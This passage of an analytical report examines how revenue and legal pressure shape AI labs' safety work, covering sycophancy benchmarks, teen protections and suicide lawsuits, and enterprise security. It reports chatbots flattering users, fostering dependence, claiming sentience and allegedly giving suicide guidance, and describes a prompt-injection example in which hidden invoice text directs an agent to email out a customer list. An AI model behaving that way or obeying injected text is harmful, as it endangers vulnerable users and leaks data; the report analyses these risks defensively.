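Most of these studies use AI models to grade the answers, and the grader often comes from one of the labs being compared. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this by having three models grade the same replies. The rankings hardly changed, but the rates of rule-breaking did. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 29 percent of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the grader, and in 41 percent when GPT-5.4 was. The Claude grader seems to have favored Claude models by a few points. GPT-6 Astra still came out ahead, so favoritism probably doesn't explain OpenAI's lead in this test.

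Tang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, so the same argument applies to their result. The ImpactBench test used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, and the four-point lead over Claude is small enough that favoritism could explain it.

Engagement hooks are the behavior most closely tied to revenue and among the hardest for AI judges to agree on. GPT-5.4 found them in 79 percent of the replies it checked, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49 percent. GPT-5.4 agreed with human graders on this question 57.5 percent of the time, not much better than chance, compared with 82.5 percent for the Claude judge. Klem and Peters had a similar problem measuring whether replies accepted the user's framing. Among the replies on which their two human graders agreed, the graders counted 30 percent as accepting it, and the AI judge counted 52 percent.

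Human graders are not perfectly consistent either. The two research assistants who graded conversations for Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately on individual replies, and each agreed more with the AI judge than with the other assistant.

Even with better grading, there would be only three labs to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ in revenue, but also in founders, staff, training data and the size of the models that researchers happened to test. Testing 100 more Claude models would make the figure for Anthropic more precise but would not show which of these differences caused it.

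### Does flattery keep people talking?

The revenue argument also assumes that flattery increases revenue, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI's A/B test supports the assumption, because users were more likely to return daily to HH, a version of GPT-4o. Klem and Peters also cite a 2026 follow-up in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. It was more than 50 percent longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. This doesn't prove that such messages kept people talking,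 because someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to send or prompt them and to stay.

Randomized experiments can separate these explanations, but the best available one did not find that chatbots are unusually habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, and 6 were still using it. For the word games, the figures were 40 and 26. People who seek out a companion may respond differently from people assigned one, so the result is weak evidence about the most attached users.

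*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who already used social chatbots. Those who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using a chatbot later. Neither using it for companionship nor telling it personal things made a detectable difference to whether they continued, which suggests that habit matters more than companionship for retention. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people, but the study was observational and can't rule out that unhappy people turned to chatbots.

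None of these studies randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and measured whether they came back. Without such a trial, nobody outside the labs can tell how much money a more flattering model would earn.

### Newer models and changes in training

The clearest pattern in the data is improvement over time. Huang and colleagues found that xAI's rate of unwanted behavior fell from 67 percent for Grok 3, the highest rate, to 14 percent for Grok 4.7, the lowest, in 19 months. A change that large is easier to explain by training than by revenue. Anthropic's rate fell from 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 to 31 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while its mix of revenue hardly changed. The rate then fell only slightly, to 29 percent for Opus 5.5 in September.

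Part of this improvement may come from the design of the test. The researchers chose which behaviors to check for partly from the mistakes of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which makes those three look worse than models not used in the selection. Labs could also have trained their September models on the opening messages, which became public in May. But Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest rates on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept private.

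Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 4.7 at telling users it was an AI when they seemed to think otherwise. Giving Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference to its overall rate. Improvement seems to depend on what a lab chooses to train for, not just on how capable the model is.

OpenAI's move into advertising in February 2026 makes it possible to check the revenue argument within one company. Its models' rate of unwanted behavior fell from 27 percent with GPT-5.5 in April to 19 percent with GPT-6 Astra in September. The rate should have risen if ads had made the models more prone to trying to hold people's attention. But OpenAI was also turning toward business customers in those months, and the test did not include the ChatGPT app, where the ads appear.

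Revenue therefore explains little about which lab's models flatter most. The differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at any one time are smaller than the changes each lab has made to its own models within about a year and a half. In the newest tests, the differences contradict the prediction. The influence of consumers is easier to see in the apps, including Anthropic's. A buyer or regulator who wants to know how a chatbot treats the public should test the app people use and retest it after each update.

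## Protecting teenagers and distressed users

A company that buys Claude for its programmers gives it to adults for work, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT to anyone aged 13 or over, at any hour and in any state of mind. ChatGPT has so many users that even very rare kinds of conversation happen many times a day. Some of these involve people considering suicide, for whom a model that flatters and agrees is most dangerous.

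### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

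According to Tech Policy Press, the family's complaint says that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, while ChatGPT continued the conversation and gave increasingly specific guidance. The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count is ambiguous because it would include any replies urging him to call a suicide hotline. The flags are stronger evidence, since they suggest that OpenAI could detect the danger but had not connected the detector to anything that would stop the conversation.

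The family blames commercial pressure. They allege that OpenAI put engagement and session length ahead of Adam's safety (Fortune, 2025), and that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety testing (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

OpenAI answered in court on November 25. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse", because its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Both sides' accounts of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI filed the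 full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, so outsiders can't check whether the family's excerpts are representative.

Seven more suits followed in early November 2025, and in February 2026 a California judge approved coordinating 12 cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The lawyers' motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the cases, five of which concern deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so protections for teenagers would not have covered three of them.

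The coordinated cases have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026. A federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself is proceeding separately, after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

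OpenAI then received 13 new complaints in two days in October, detailed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The attorneys general also describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

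One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI can't point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did in Adam's case. The group expects this suit to join the coordinated proceeding, where the main question of whether ChatGPT caused these deaths is still undecided.

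### How many users show signs of distress

Two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
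|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. That figure equals about 1.25 million messages a day, based on the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT handled daily in mid-2025. The three groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added.

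To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each kind of distress appears in conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to look for the signs in real traffic. Anything this rare is hard to measure. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and the system catches 80 percent of them, or 1,200. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it would report about 2,200 people in total, nearly half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish the error rates others would need to correct for them.

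The estimates also count signs in text, not diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Some people who already have suicidal thoughts will talk to a chatbot about them. If the rates had stayed the same, 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026 would show signs of suicidal planning. That number is a guess, because both the models and the users have changed since the estimates were made.

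### Clinicians, routing and measured results

OpenAI published a post about planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. A week later it announced a 120-day plan, under which it began using reasoning models for conversations that showed acute distress. It said these models apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

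Routing these conversations to a reasoning model costs more per reply, but they are so rare that the total is small. If each reply cost ten times the 0.4 cents estimated earlier for an average reply, routing all 1.25 million messages a day would cost $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. That is roughly 0.2 percent of what OpenAI spent on running its models in 2025, so cost does not explain why it did not start sooner.

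The company also changed the model itself. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people and avoid affirming delusions, among other things. In OpenAI's reported results, the first two columns of figures show how much unwanted responses fell, and the last shows how often the model behaved as OpenAI wanted in automated tests of difficult conversations.

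| Area | Fall in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence, because people who treat patients made them. For the other measures, OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and graded the results. The clinicians' ratings show a real improvement, though a smaller one than the automated scores might suggest. That comparison is rough, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not August's GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

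August's GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only about a quarter of the hardest mental health conversations, and little more than two months later its successor did so in nine out of ten. That suggests the earlier model failed mostly because OpenAI hadn't trained it properly for these conversations, rather than because the problem was too hard for its researchers. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, so this work will continue after the original deadline.

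### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, change some settings and receive a warning in certain high-risk situations. The controls help only if the teenager has an account that a parent knows about.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide on January 20, 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies stricter rules. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access with a selfie check, according to TestingCatalog (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that internal testing found an error rate of about 10 percent. If that rate applied equally to adults and minors, the system would treat one in 10 minors as adults. Those errors are less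 likely to be corrected than the reverse, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain.

In August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures in a separate version of the app. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the system automatically places users there if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if it estimates they are under 18. In this version ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and if they ask it to do their homework, it steers them toward working through the problem. With these rules, OpenAI gives up some of the warmth that brings people back to a chatbot.

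Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found failures in five key areas of the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that guardrails did not work as promised. OpenAI has since promised to withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the 200 police referrals, so it is unclear whether the number is high or low.

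ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* lists the specific changes the Raines had asked the court to order. Comparing them with the changes OpenAI made voluntarily shows which kinds of safety work the company found acceptable.

| What the Raines asked for | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|
| Age verification for every user | Estimates ages, and checks adults who say the estimate is wrong |
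| Parental controls for minors | Introduced them for linked accounts |
| An automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm | Sends sensitive conversations to safer models and points users to crisis lines |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Publishes results of its own tests |

OpenAI accepted the changes that keep the app easy to join and let the company judge its own work. Verifying everyone's age would put off many adults, some for good privacy reasons. OpenAI has a better case for continuing conversations about suicide, because ending the conversation may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The benefit to users of avoiding an outside audit is harder to see.

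### The adult mode

In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine suit, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to start in December, then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In late March it shelved the plan without setting a new date.

The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, describes several objections. Engineers found it hard to train a model that produced legal sexual content but not illegal scenarios. OpenAI's advisers warned that explicit chats could lead to unhealthy attachment, and some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission. Errors in age prediction meant many minors might get access. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside."

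These objections arrived together, so it is hard to say which one was decisive. Most were already foreseeable when OpenAI announced the feature in October. By March, OpenAI had also begun shifting toward business customers and had just told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among its main risks. The investors' reasoning is less reassuring than the outcome, because it implies that a more profitable version might have gone ahead.

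OpenAI said it would do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before releasing ChatGPT's adult content option. In September 2026 the option still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The plan for an adult mode worried OpenAI's own advisers, but it also gave the company a commercial reason to build the age-prediction system that now places teenagers in a safer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI needed to recognize minors both to protect them and to sell explicit content to everyone else. Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* described the January launch as a step toward the adult mode.

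### Anthropic's age limit and Google's child accounts

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. It loses little revenue from this rule because it sells mainly to businesses and few teenagers can pay for a coding agent. It also doesn't have to design a version for 13-year-olds, but it still has to find minors who sign up.

Despite the age limit, Anthropic lets businesses offer minors products built on Claude models if they add safeguards. This leaves those businesses with much of the daily work of protecting young users.

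In June 2025, two months before the Raine suit, Anthropic also published a study of how people use Claude for emotional support, which began with about 4.5 million chats from free and Pro accounts. An automated tool grouped the chats so that researchers did not have to read them. About 2.9 percent were emotional or personal, such as requests for relationship advice, and fewer than 0.5 percent involved companionship or role-play. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' language became slightly more positive as they talked, but the study could not measure whether they felt better the next day.

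Anthropic's 2.9 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 percent, because Anthropic counted conversations about ordinary personal problems, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of an unhealthy attachment. At the time of the study, Anthropic had no large companionship business to defend and wasn't responding to a death, so the most likely explanation for the work is its researchers' own interest.

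Google has gone further than OpenAI in offering its chatbot to children. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to children under 13, who are too young to sign up for ChatGPT, if their parents manage their accounts through Google's Family Link service. It also provides Gemini to schools. Offering Gemini through these accounts has a safety advantage, because Google knows which ones belong to children and doesn't have to guess from their conversations.

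Google's best-known lawsuit over a child's death, however, concerned another company's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In an early ruling, the court treated the app as a product and let claims against a supplier of the underlying technology go forward, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Character.AI and Google settled in early 2026, so the case will not produce a final judgment. But the ruling still matters to any lab that sells models to app makers, including Anthropic, because a contract with a business may not protect the lab from a lawsuit by the family of that business's user.

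### Character.AI and the business of companionship

Character.AI let people create and talk to chatbot characters, which served as friends, romantic partners and therapists. It mostly sold companionship, so it could not make distressed or attached users a small part of its business, as OpenAI could. Investors once valued the company at more than a billion dollars, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*).

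Lawsuits were only part of the reason. Bankruptcy documents show that the company had large legal fees but also spent far more on running the platform than it earned (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Character.AI had the engagement that consumer companies want but could not turn it into enough revenue.

The bankruptcy created another danger for users, because their conversations were among the few assets the company had left to sell. The company had accounts for more than 21 million Americans, at least 2.1 million of them minors, according to the state attorneys general. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me."

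The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, formed one day before Character.AI chose the company's $10 million offer to open the auction. A judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale and that the original deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

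The same bidder won in early December with an offer that included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to a little over a dollar per account and less than 1 percent of what Google paid two years earlier. Character.AI now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, so the states' objections may have protected these children before any judge ruled on them.

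### What moved the money

OpenAI does not publish a budget for this work, so the dates have to serve as evidence of what it was responding to.

| Date | Outside pressure | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | Criticism of sycophancy since April | Adds reminders to take a break |
| August 26 to September 2, 2025 | The Raine suit | Announces safeguards and a 120-day plan |
| October 2025 | Raine suit continues | Announces the adult mode, then publishes its mental health estimates |
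| January 2026 | At least eight private suits | Introduces age prediction |
| March 2026 | Objections from staff, advisers and investors | Shelves the adult mode |
| June to August 2026 | Florida's suit, a subpoena from several states, and court action against Meta over teenagers | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |

Lawsuits explain the timing best. OpenAI announced more for distressed users in the week after the Raine suit than in the months before it, though its income had not changed. Staff had probably begun some of the work already, as the break reminders suggest, because OpenAI can't have designed everything in a week. The suit seems to have sped up those projects. It did not make OpenAI cautious in general, since the company announced sexually explicit chats less than two months later.

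Regulators mattered more in 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida sued. In the month of the launch, Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. A New Mexico court also ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers that August, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI could see what states were likely to demand of it next. The launch didn't prevent the October suits, but states usually prepare such cases for months, so it may have come too late to influence them.

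OpenAI earned little directly from vulnerable users, so it had no strong financial reason to keep them dependent, whatever it gained from making ChatGPT agreeable to users in general. If all 1.2 million people with signs of emotional attachment had paid $20 a month, that would have brought in $288 million a year, about 2 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If only one in fifteen had paid, as among users generally, the total would have been $19 million. Teenagers bring in even less, since OpenAI tries not to show them ads.

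The main effect of OpenAI's consumer strategy was to expose the company to the risks of serving teenagers and distressed users. OpenAI has to protect teenagers because it wants them as users, perhaps as future subscribers. Anthropic could exclude them without giving up much, so it has little need for a teen version and doesn't offer one. Staff and clinicians then shaped what OpenAI built, most clearly in the model's training and in the objections to the adult mode.

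Legal pressure is also a flawed way to get safety work funded, because it favors harms that a jury can understand and victims who attract sympathy. Much of OpenAI's most visible work since the Raine suit has been for teenagers, though three of the five people who died in the cases described in the lawyers' motion were adults. Those adults would have depended on the general changes to the model, which OpenAI measured in detail in October 2025. A new version could weaken those changes without anyone outside the company noticing at first.

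## Security, data retention and misuse controls for business customers

Lawsuits drove much of OpenAI's work to protect teenagers and distressed users. Business customers can apply pressure earlier by refusing to sign a contract until a lab meets their security requirements. They readily pay for protection against attackers, but they have resisted controls that let a lab store their data or limit what they do with a model.

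### Prompt injection

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize invoices from its suppliers. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the company's customer list to an outside address. A person would not notice the instruction, but the agent may follow it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the invoice as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to distinguish instructions from data.

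A chatbot that can only produce text does little damage when a prompt injection succeeds. The danger is greatest when an agent can see private files, read text from outsiders and send information out, a combination that Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". Many useful office agents do all three. A company can protect itself by blocking outgoing email, for example, but then the agent does less work and the lab sells fewer tokens. A lab therefore earns more if its agents resist injection better, because customers can safely give them more work.

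When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison by the security firm Gray Swan, which had tested models from all three labs against especially strong prompt injections. A single attempt succeeded about 5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and about 13 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded in 63 percent of cases against Opus 4.5 and roughly 90 percent against the other two.

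If every attempt had the same independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, so Opus 4.5 must have resisted some kinds of attack almost completely. But an attacker can easily send a company 100 emails, so the 63 percent is more relevant to a buyer than the 5 percent. These models are now a year old, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to publish a test in which its own model did best.

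Consumer agents now create the same demand, so OpenAI would need research on prompt injection even if it had no business customers. Its Dots read email and web pages and can spend money, and its Atlas browser had raised the problem earlier. In December 2025 OpenAI described training an AI attacker to find prompt injections that worked on Atlas, and warned that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In ChatGPT Wallet, an approval step and substitute card details limit the damage an injection can do. A large company can have its security staff restrict an agent, while a person paying $20 a month mostly depends on OpenAI's default settings.

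### Why misuse monitoring needs stored requests

Prompt injection harms the customer, so both the customer and the lab want to prevent it. Their interests diverge when the lab wants to check whether the customer, or someone using the customer's stolen password, is misusing the model.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 as a model that needed extra safeguards and began keeping its prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offered it. The rule affected organizations that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that nothing changed for individual subscribers, whose chats the company already kept for safety purposes.

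Anthropic wanted the records because a skilled attacker can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An IT worker might routinely ask either question, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

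A simplified calculation shows how much the records help. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and one kind of request is twice as common from attackers as from ordinary developers. A single such request raises the odds to about 1 in 50,000, far too low to justify any action. Twenty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, making it roughly ten to one that the account belongs to an attacker.

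An honest security engineer will also send many requests of the same kind, so real requests aren't independent and the evidence would be weaker than this. But if a system deletes each request before reading the next, its probability estimate never rises above 1 in 50,000.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds a reason for monitoring that businesses find easier to accept. Some misuse involves credentials stolen from a customer, and these cases are hard to detect without watching the account's traffic for unusual behavior.

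### What customers objected to

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the policy essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes unhappiness among customers in regulated industries. The site also reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 over data retention, even though it sells the model through its cloud.

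Banks, law firms and other businesses must follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Those rules might not permit an Anthropic employee to check a flagged conversation that contains such material. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts.

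Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also linked the 30-day window to a White House order that set up voluntary sharing of frontier models with the government before release. It called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The link is loose, because sharing a model does not mean sharing customers' conversations with it, but a cautious compliance department might still hesitate.

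Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problem in its prospectus, and he lists the problem among the causes of the weak third quarter. The dates fit, because customers who needed zero retention could not use Fable in July and August. The effect on sales is hard to separate from the effects of the unpopular Opus models and a strong rival from OpenAI.

### Two compromises

On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible API customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. The table compares the two approaches using the labs' own descriptions, including OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

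| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the requests stay | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds |
| What the lab's staff see | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The type and severity of a problem, without the text |
| Who follows up an alert | The customer's own staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI can restrict the account |

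Both systems let software look for patterns across many requests without showing the text to the lab's employees. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said his bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic collected such endorsements for its announcement, so they are weak evidence of how many customers remained unhappy.

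Anthropic does not charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Anthropic earns money from the research only by making Fable acceptable to companies that would otherwise refuse it. In this case, business demand led to an improvement in safety technology that neither side would have needed if customers had accepted the 30-day rule.

The compromise is weaker when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. A bank will want to act on an alert about a stolen password, but a company will not want to act on one about a fraud its own managers are planning. OpenAI keeps a signal it can use to cut off such a customer, while Anthropic leaves more of the follow-up to the customer. An attacker could also spread the work over accounts at several companies, which may make the pattern harder to see if each company's records stay separate.

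Anthropic also relaxed its 30-day retention rule before the replacement was ready. In September, only about three weeks after calling retention essential, it began letting eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this arrangement as temporary and open to withdrawal by the company. Filters still check each request in real time, but for these customers Anthropic gave up the ability to compare requests over time, which was the reason for the 30-day rule. The gap lasted nearly three months, until late November, when enterprise customers could begin keeping the records on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

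Competition probably made the exemption more urgent, because OpenAI had just confirmed Anthropic's fear that rivals would not follow. But it can't explain the new system itself, because the 13 days between the two announcements were too short to consult 100 companies and design a product.

Individual users have had no such bargaining power. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic did not have to renegotiate with its own subscribers. This makes one part of safety work easier for a consumer-led lab, because it can monitor most of its users for misuse by default. An enterprise-led lab may have to negotiate with its most valuable customers to do the same.

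### Revenue from customers who break the rules

A lab can lose revenue when its monitoring catches customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives the same range after Anthropic amended the filing in November. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

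The estimate covers what these customers paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access. Anthropic does not identify them, and the estimate may combine very different violations. Someone who uses Claude to write malware breaks the usage policy, but a firm that resells access without permission may break only the commercial terms. Dangerous use could therefore account for much less than 5 percent of revenue. The estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the violations it has found. It warned investors that the estimate may change as its monitoring improves.

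A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the cost of full enforcement. Kahn's figures for the first half of the year imply that serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. If that held for all nine months, losing all these customers from the start would have reduced profit by $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion, more than the company's operating loss of $1.26 billion for the period. The real cost would have been lower, because Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter and could have used the freed capacity to serve others.

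The effect on growth might be more noticeable to investors. If rule-breakers supplied 6 percent of one quarter's revenue and Anthropic removed all of them before the next, 20 percent growth in sales to everyone else would raise total revenue by only about 13 percent. This would reduce growth only once, but a newly listed company may find even one such quarter hard to explain. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that enforcement could slow its growth and make results less predictable.

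Usage-based billing gives a lab some reason to look less carefully for misuse, since a violator keeps paying until caught. Anthropic nonetheless expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, shortly before it filed to go public, when high growth would have been especially useful. Principle and the possible cost of missing a violation may both have played a part. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even with enforcement, some customers evade the safeguards or return with new accounts.

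Anthropic had deliberately given up revenue before. In September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in China and certain other countries to any company majority-owned by owners from those countries, wherever it operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce sales by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

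Anthropic cited national security, including foreign governments' power to demand data, and said it also wanted to prevent rivals from using Claude to advance their own AI. The policy fits the founders' political beliefs and protects the company against competitors, so it is unclear from the policy alone which motive mattered more.

### Restricted access to cyber and biology abilities

Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a small group of users because it feared misuse. About two months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5, which has similar abilities, to businesses and paying subscribers, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*. Forrester describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards apply to all its users, but Anthropic lifts some of them for approved Mythos users. At launch, Fable's safeguards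 sent high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

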